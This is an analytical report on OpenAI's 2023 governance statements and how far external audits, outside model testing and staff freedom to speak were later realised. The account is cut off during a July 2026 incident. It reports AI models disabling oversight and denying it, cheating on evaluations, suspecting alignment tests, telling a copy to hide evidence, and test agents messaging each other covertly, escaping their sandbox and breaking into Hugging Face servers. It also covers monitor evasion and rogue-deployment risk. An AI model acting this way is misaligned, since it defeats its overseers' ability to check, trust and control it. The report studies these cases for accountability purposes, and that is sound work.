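# OpenAI's 2023 governance commitments and what the company did afterwards

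## What did OpenAI say in 2023, and how binding was it?

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make sure it benefits all of humanity. In 2023, OpenAI defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". By early that year, a nonprofit still formally controlled OpenAI, but the company now had shareholders and a reported $10 billion from Microsoft. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had introduced hundreds of millions of people to OpenAI within three months, according to VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post*. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023.

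In 2023, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published statements saying that AGI developers should let outsiders audit their systems, follow public standards for releasing and stopping models, coordinate with rivals, give governments information about large training runs, and become more careful as AGI came closer. Almost none of this was legally binding on OpenAI, and much of it was not a promise.

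### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

OpenAI published Altman's post *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023. In it, Altman argued mainly for gradual release. He held that society will cope better with a slow transition to AGI than with a sudden one, so a developer should deploy successively stronger systems, learn from them while the stakes are fairly low, and give governments time to regulate. This approach needs a limit, because at some point a system may be too dangerous to learn about by deploying it. Altman gave one in two sentences, writing that OpenAI was "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" and that it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

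OpenAI proposed outside controls in one short paragraph. It said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also called for public standards for when a developer should stop a training run (the long computation in which a model learns), decide that a model is safe to release, or pull one from use. Major governments, it said, should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. It added that it "may be important" later to get independent review before training starts, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power, or compute, used for new models.

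How far each statement binds OpenAI depends on its wording. Altman wrote of audits, "We will talk about this in more detail later this year", which is a promise with a deadline, but only a promise to talk. "Becoming increasingly cautious" describes how OpenAI was supposedly already behaving, and only implies that it will be more cautious later. The statements on audits, public standards and government insight all begin with "we think", which makes them opinions about good practice. The opinion on audits still carries some weight because it covers "efforts like ours", which plainly includes OpenAI. If the company skipped audits after calling them important, it should explain why, but it would not have broken a promise.

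Altman also pointed to three safeguards that OpenAI already had. The nonprofit could override the interests of the for-profit side, and a cap on shareholders' returns was meant to weaken the incentive to take catastrophic risks for money. Both were part of the company's structure, so they could not lapse through neglect. The third was a clause in the Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, and its verb, "commit", is far stronger than any in the paragraph on audits. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the clause reads, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

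Before publishing the post, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* compares the draft with the final text. Soares had objected that work on capabilities traditionally runs far ahead of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The published post has a new sentence there about the importance of raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. The draft also included a commitment to "significantly change our plans" if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. Soares found this too vague and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which made the commitment clearer but narrower, because OpenAI could change its deployment plans without changing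 how it trained new models.

### "Governance of superintelligence"

Three months later, on 22 May, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They asked for some coordination among the leading developers. Governments might combine the existing efforts into one project, or the developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might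 one day require.

The table lists the statements in both posts that someone could check against later conduct.

| Subject | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2023** | | |
| Audits | "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems" | Opinion, covering "efforts like ours" |
| More on audits | "in more detail later this year" | Promise with a deadline |
| Review before training | "may be important to get independent review" | Tentative opinion, "at some point" |
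| Compute | "limit the rate of growth of compute" | Tentative opinion, for the most advanced developers |
| Stopping, releasing and withdrawing models | "public standards" | Opinion; no word on who writes them |
| Governments | "insight about training runs above a certain scale" | Opinion; no scale given |
| Caution | "becoming increasingly cautious" | Description of current conduct |
| Attitude to risk | "operate as if these risks are existential" | Promise without a test |
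| Deployment | "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" | Conditional promise; OpenAI judges the condition |
| Safety research | "ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases" | Opinion; no measure given |
| Slowing down | "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" | Opinion: "will likely be important" |
| Public say | "great scrutiny" and "public consultation for major decisions" | Opinion about all AGI developers |
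| Helping a rival | "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing" | Description of a conditional commitment in the Charter |
| Profit | "a cap on the returns our shareholders can earn" | Description of company structure |
| Control | "a nonprofit that governs us" | Description of company structure |
| **May 2023** | | |
| Pace of progress | "limited to a certain rate per year" | One option among several |
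| International authority | "inspect systems, require audits" | Forecast of what the world will "likely" need |
| First steps by companies | "voluntarily agree to begin implementing elements" | Suggestion |
| Public oversight | "must have strong public oversight" | Firm opinion, for the most powerful systems |

One passage in the May post is in tension with OpenAI's February statement that it should undergo audits before releasing new systems. Under the heading "What's not in scope", the founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They said the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies.

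A company can volunteer for audits and still oppose a law that forces them on everyone, and the February statement was about what leading developers should do, while the May statement was mostly about what a regulator should require. But the two are consistent only if OpenAI went on volunteering for audits of models below the threshold, and the founders did not write that it would. They also did not say where the threshold was, and Quartz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which models the exemption covered. Without a number, the exemption could cover nearly any model that OpenAI might want to release next.

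OpenAI did have a working capability threshold of its own. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), its October update for the UK AI Safety Summit, describes a board run jointly with Microsoft that had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model to reach that level, so it needed a special review by the two companies with the largest stake in releasing it, although in May it had seemed not to need an outside audit.

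### The firmer pledges of the same year

Later in 2023 the verbs got stronger. On 21 July seven companies, OpenAI among them, accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had coordinated. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to:

1. test models for dangerous behaviour, with both internal and external testers ("red-teaming")
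2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop ways to mark or detect AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
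8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

External red-teaming is the closest of these to the audits OpenAI mentioned in February, but it is much weaker than an audit. Outsiders attack the model and tell the company what they found, but nobody has to verify the company's safety claims against a standard.

The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the commitments as non-binding. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every much stronger model since then, but if the frontier moves, they don't cover a new OpenAI model that only matches a rival's best. OpenAI at first read the scope broadly. In the October update, it counted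 its image generator DALL-E 3 as covered, and it published a system card, a report on the model's risks and safety tests, before release.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues replaced them. OpenAI clearly adopted them, since it published the full text under its own name in *Moving AI governance forward*. It made further voluntary commitments at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and OpenAI (2025) wrote before the Paris summit that it "remains committed" to the summit commitments.

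Only one of the July pledges included a number, and OpenAI made it alone. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced a new team that would try to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. "We are dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date", they wrote, over those four years. The pledge was less precise than it looks. The 20% referred to compute secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2% of the total. The compute was for work on the problem by "many teams", not only the new one. By October, OpenAI had changed "are dedicating" to "plan to dedicate". One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that nobody ever explained whether the figure meant 5% a year for four years, 20% every year, or very little until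 the last year. The magazine's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, setting out rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. The framework repeated the February line about caution almost word for word, with a link to the post. Its commitment to audits was firmer than before. OpenAI had earlier written "We think it's important" about audits, and now wrote that its risk evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties", who would either reproduce the results or review the methods. But the framework no longer called for an audit before each release. Audits would happen at a pace set by an internal advisory group, or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one. Two worked examples in the framework do include an outside audit at the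 decisive moment, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

### First reactions

Readers noticed at once that the promises in the February post were soft, though they disagreed about how much that mattered. Some were grateful, including a Twitter user quoted by VentureBeat who thanked Altman and asked for more reassurance of this kind. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had objections that did not depend on how strong the promises were. She called the post "just gross" and objected that OpenAI thought it was in a position to decide what benefits humanity. She also rejected the premise that its products were leading to AGI. Futurism's *Experts slam OpenAI's meaningless new promises about AGI* quotes her as saying, "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI".

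People who took AGI seriously tended to welcome OpenAI's statement but doubt its plan. In *AI #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement a pleasant surprise and a step forward, but noted that OpenAI still intended to proceed at full speed. Soares praised several sentences but wrote that OpenAI did not look on track to live up to them.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil on climate change. The oil company promises to do everything environmentalists ask, with firm commitments, once climate change "starts to be a real threat", and to keep pumping oil until then. An environmentalist might welcome the statement but wonder who decides when that moment has come, and whether a company that makes its money from oil will ever recognize it. Alexander granted that the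 case for waiting is better for AI, because weak models do little harm and studying stronger ones may teach researchers more. But he objected to OpenAI's pace, arguing that a developer that believed in gradual adjustment would release a system, wait for society and safety researchers to catch up, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and had GPT-4 on the way.

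Even so, Alexander thought OpenAI had "voluntarily added things that look like commitments" in the post, and that the sensible response was to thank the company and hold it to them. Holding it to the Charter clause meant settling in advance who decides what counts as AGI, which rivals are safety-conscious, and when one of them has a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked for firmer trigger conditions "to prevent goalpost-moving later" and set a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether anything had come of it.

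### Four verdicts

OpenAI's commitments were worded so unevenly that judging whether it kept them requires rules set in advance. The July commitments, for example, gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025)SPLIT them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each a verbatim excerpt, and answered them using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A missing document scored zero. OpenAI ranked first of 16 companies, with 83%.

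Keeping to the exact wording of the 2023 posts is right, but company documents alone are not enough to assess them, because a developer cannot certify its own independent audit. Where a statement involves outsiders, the evidence must also come from them, such as the auditor's report, the agency's agreement, or the text of the law. Anonymous press accounts carry some weight when several agree and the company does not rebut them, but less than a document does.

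A statement is *met* when public evidence shows that OpenAI did what it described in every case the statement covers. The promise to say more about audits during 2023 is only just met, because of the December framework. *Partly met* means that OpenAI did what it described for some models but not others, or did something recognisably weaker, such as letting outsiders run a short test instead of an audit. *Departed from* requires a documented act or policy change that goes against the statement, or a deadline that passed with nothing done. OpenAI's reasons belong beside that verdict but do not change it, and an openly announced reversal is still a departure. *Not yet testable* is for statements whose condition has not arisen, or whose terms are too loose for any available evidence to settle. Silence alone does not prove a departure unless OpenAI had promised to publish something.

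These verdicts compare what OpenAI did with what it said, without considering how binding its statements were. Acting against a stated opinion is inconsistent but doesn't break a promise, and OpenAI made far fewer promises in 2023 than its tone suggested.

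## Were OpenAI's models independently audited before release?

Outside organisations tested many of OpenAI's main models before release, beginning with GPT-4 in early 2023, but nothing on the public record shows that any of them carried out an independent audit. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise to have its risk evaluations audited. The tests still improved a good deal over this period, and by 2026 OpenAI was letting outsiders see more.

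### What would count as an audit

Altman did not say in February 2023 what he meant by an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later gave a detailed definition. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test OpenAI's models. Some of these people would gain if audits became normal, but they also have first-hand knowledge of the current arrangements.

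They define an auditor as someone who verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Suppose OpenAI reports that a new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. A tester can put biology questions to the model and publish the score. An auditor would also examine how OpenAI reached its conclusion, under what conditions it ran its tests and whether it left out bad results, and judge whether the company had followed its own rules.

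Such an audit covers the company as well as the model. A model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it, for instance if someone steals it or it goes wrong while doing the company's own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

Audits differ in how much certainty they give, and the paper ranks them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, which clearly include OpenAI.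 Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Most outside assessors today work only from public information and public products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A developer may also change the model, or the software around it, within days of an assessment, and the old findings are then misleading about the new version.

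The core of the 2026 definition, an outsider checking claims against a standard, is what auditing already meant in accounting. It therefore seems fair to apply that core to a 2023 statement, even though the full definition is presented as deliberately ambitious. OpenAI also drew a similar line in its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, which listed "Audits" and "External access" as separate measures and put the testing of new models by outside researchers and governments under external access.

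### The audit clause and its replacement

OpenAI also used that framework to keep its promise to say more about audits before the end of 2023, in one bullet point and two worked examples. In the bullet point, OpenAI pledged that its risk evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties", along with the measures it took to reduce the risks.

OpenAI did not name an auditor, explain what would qualify one, or say that the findings would be published. An internal Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place. The group answered to the company's leadership, which appointed its members and made the final decisions unless the board overruled them.

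The clause lasted sixteen months, until OpenAI replaced the whole framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released its reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no equivalent. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It will let outsiders attack the safeguards if it thinks the release warrants that and good testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. The framework mentions independent auditors only in the part on security controls, where they check whether OpenAI protects its systems from intruders, not whether a model is dangerous.

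A change log at the back lists twelve key changes. In it, OpenAI acknowledges giving safety drills a lower priority, but it does not mention audits, which were in the same short list as the drills in 2023. The closest thing to an explanation is a passage in which OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. More frequent releases are a fair reason not to delay each one for an outside audit, but the old clause never required that, because it let OpenAI decide how often to hold audits.

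OpenAI replaced "will be audited" with a conditional offer of testing. This is a documented change of policy, so OpenAI *departed from* its promise. It is harder to tell whether any audits took place in the sixteen months, because OpenAI never promised to publish them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) gives a general account of its work with outside assessors since GPT-4. It describes independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try out a model. Its one example of a methods review dates from August 2025, after OpenAI had removed the clause.

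The outside review of gpt-oss came close to what the clause had described, because the clause let auditors check OpenAI's methods instead of reproducing its results. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It retrained one of them itself, then asked outside assessors to check the experiment. Over several weeks, the assessors saw the test records and sent recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewing the method made sense because few outsiders have the computing power to repeat an experiment of that size, but OpenAI still chose the question and decided which recommendations to adopt.

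OpenAI loosened the wording again in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European rules. Under this framework, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", who may include third-party evaluators. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

### The outside tests from GPT-4 to o3

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can act on their own, has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, when METR was still called ARC Evals. It accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI and other developers give it free access and usage credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

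The team tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and found them ineffective at all three. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the tests were limited because the team could not retrain GPT-4 to bring out hidden abilities and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

METR published its report on the preview version of o1, OpenAI's first line of reasoning models, on the day of the preview's release in September 2024. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and scheming, evaluated the full o1 later that year. It found that when instructions gave the model a strong enough goal, it sometimes tried to switch off oversight and then usually denied doing so. These findings were published after OpenAI reviewed Apollo's report for confidentiality and accuracy, which is some evidence against the suspicion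 that OpenAI uses its review to suppress unfavorable findings.

Outside testers often had little time. For GPT-4.5, in February 2025, METR received an earlier version of the model one week before release, with some technical background and a selection of OpenAI's own test results. METR wrote that it tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released that April, "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task step by step. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also caught o3 cheating on some tasks to raise its score. It added that testing capabilities before release, however well done, is not enough to manage the risks.

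METR's test of o3 reaches AAL-1 at most on the assurance scale. METR had access to the model before its public release, which puts the test above most outside assessments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the company's own evaluations and determined that o3 stayed below High, the lower of the framework's two danger levels, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An auditor would have examined the evidence for that conclusion and said whether it held up. METR instead ran its own tasks, which gave a useful second opinion on how well o3 works autonomously but could not show whether OpenAI was right about biological weapons.

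METR also had no standard to apply in its test. It reported on what o3 could do, not on whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, which was then one day old. METR could not read o3's written reasoning, so it could not easily tell whether the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI first gave METR that kind of access with GPT-5. The test also did not cover OpenAI's security, its internal use of o3 or how it decided to release the model. To reach AAL-2, METR would have needed access to all of these, and enough independent evidence to rely less on what OpenAI told it.

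### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

The test of GPT-5 four months later was much better. METR could now use AI to go through the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But METR had to take at least some of those answers on trust, which is typical of AAL-1.

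OpenAI arranged for METR and other outside testers to assess GPT-5 for risks including scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Testers working on biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety measures, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what it had removed from the public report: context on that interim report, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and details of the checklist. He wrote that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or the tone.

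METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, before its release in November 2025, and described the work as both an evaluation and a risk assessment (METR, 2025).

As the models grew stronger, the results became harder to interpret. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that came from cheating. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives both figures and presents the correction as good practice.

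Apollo ran into a different problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate failure. It told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn something. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly almost every time, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. A model may behave differently when it does not suspect a test. Apollo could see the suspicion only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning.

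By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating had overwhelmed the measurement. METR (2026) found more of it than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task the model smuggled code into its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Everything then depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
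|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, but METR relied partly on OpenAI's own figures to answer the question where an outside check matters most.

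METR had a lot of access by the standards of earlier tests. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and an account of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had told another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade the monitors. METR wrote that no test before release can settle whether such a model behaves better or is evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

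GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI had said that it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model's capabilities, wording that left the choice of testers to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute examined the model's alignment. METR's list of model reports, which runs to 22 September 2026, has no entry for GPT-6 Astra.

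### What the testers agree to

For years the public could not see the contracts behind these tests. This was one of Brundage and colleagues' complaints about the whole industry, though OpenAI had published excerpts from its own contracts two months before their paper came out. All of OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and make sure the facts are right.

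The definition of confidential information is broad, covering the contract terms themselves and anything a tester produces by using a model that OpenAI has not released. A tester who found something alarming in the week before a launch could therefore tell OpenAI but not the public, unless OpenAI agreed or the law required disclosure. Findings about versions that OpenAI never releases stay confidential after the launch. Those versions include models with the safety training removed, which best show what a model could do if misused. In one excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets.

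OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors who want to test the next model still need OpenAI to invite them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and researchers to look for ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they examine. OpenAI has disclosed its general policy but not what each assessor receives.

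METR has defended the arrangement on the grounds that developers should be able to share technical details without having them published. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for protecting confidentiality, not for approving conclusions about risk. OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report changed none of the conclusions. But METR told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

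In its May 2026 guidance on test quality, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, whether that is about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. It also asks them to describe the harness (OpenAI's word for the software around the model) and the budget of time and computing, and to report how they checked for problems that could spoil a result, such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, sandbagging and answers the model had already seen in training.

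Much of this is good advice, and it addresses METR's complaint about o3, where simple scaffolds probably made the model look weaker than it was. OpenAI now shares instructions for getting the best performance out of its models and asks capability testers to run at least a baseline on Codex, its own coding agent. It is somewhat awkward for a company to advise outsiders on how to test its models, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria. But this advice pushes capability scores up, which makes a model look more dangerous, so it does not obviously serve OpenAI's interests. The guidance does not address how long testers get, who decides what they may publish, or whether anyone outside the company checks its decision to release, which are the matters that separate a test from an audit.

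### The Frontier Risk Report

METR came closer than anyone else to auditing OpenAI when it examined the company alongside Anthropic, Google and Meta in February and March 2026, but that work was not tied to a release. It published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used AI agents in their own work. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

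It split the problem into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but did much worse at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks, or to appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken drastic action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught a lot of bad behaviour but varied in quality. At Anthropic, a METR researcher playing a hostile AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though METR judged that current models would find this very hard.

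METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and might have reason to. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written partly for its donors, calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. It expects more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

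Compared with the o3 test, this is a large step towards AAL-2. METR examined the companies, including their unreleased models, and could compare what one told it with what it saw at another. It also wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report, according to METR. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, calls the project a pilot whose terms METR had to negotiate with the participants.

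It was still not a full audit. METR studied one kind of risk and left out others, such as misuse by criminals, and it had no agreed standard that a company could pass or fail. Some of the evidence was the companies' own statements, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. The most searching part was the attack on the monitors, for which the researcher had weeks of access to internal systems, but it took place at Anthropic, not OpenAI. The company reports are private, so outsiders cannot read what METR concluded about OpenAI in particular.

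METR thinks that examining a company at regular intervals is more promising than examining each model just before release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and if the danger is that the model acts on its own, an audit just before launch comes too late. The audits in the 2023 statement, "before releasing new systems", may therefore have been planned for the wrong time. METR's website lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

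OpenAI has *partly met* what it said in February 2023 about audits before release. It gave outsiders early access to successive major models, and that access became deeper, but they used it to test the models rather than audit them. Other developers have not done better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment among the companies it grades, partly because of its varied work with external testers. In 2023 OpenAI could reasonably qualify its plans with "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". That excuse is weaker now that METR has examined four companies, including OpenAI, in two months, although one nonprofit could hardly do the same for every developer and every kind of risk.

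## Could staff and outside investigators report what happened inside OpenAI?

Staff and outside investigators could report what happened inside OpenAI, but mostly on terms the company chose. In a February 2023 post, Altman called for "great scrutiny" of every effort to build AGI but didn't say how much would be enough. Scrutinising the company as well as its models requires people who see how it works from the inside and are free to talk about it.

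OpenAI has *partly met* the statement. Until May 2024, it made departing staff choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. It then dropped those terms. In 2026 it let outsiders investigate a serious accident and invited four organisations to study its models in its offices, but it decided what they could look at and kept some control over what they could publish.

### The exit agreements

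In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even telling someone that the agreement existed would break it. OpenAI also used ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and true statements about things the public already knows. For example, a former safety researcher who had signed could not complain that OpenAI was neglecting its 20% compute pledge, and outsiders could not know that the researcher's silence was part of a deal.

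The pressure to sign came from equity. OpenAI paid staff partly in a form of shares that vested, or became theirs, as they worked. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose even their vested shares, which might be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

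Altman responded on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. The incorporation documents for the company that handled employees' equity gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. They bore Altman's signature and were dated April 2023, two months after the post that called for great scrutiny. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But OpenAI staff had told departing employees that not signing could affect their equity, so some managers must have known how the company used the clause.

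Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

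Hilton was one of more than a dozen current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed an open letter that June, reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes. Someone who warns that a company is legally building something dangerous may have no protection. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

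A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. It later published its policy on raising concerns, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI was the only company in its index to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

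It was still unclear whether OpenAI would fire someone for speaking up. It had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, in April 2024. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to his account, as Mowshowitz retells it in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for this, and before his dismissal the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and the team's loyalty. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information and denied that it had fired him for raising concerns. He said he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. Two years later, much the same dispute arose over three more researchers.

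### The break-in at Hugging Face

By then outsiders had a much stronger reason to want to know what happened inside OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal system, got online and began to cooperate.

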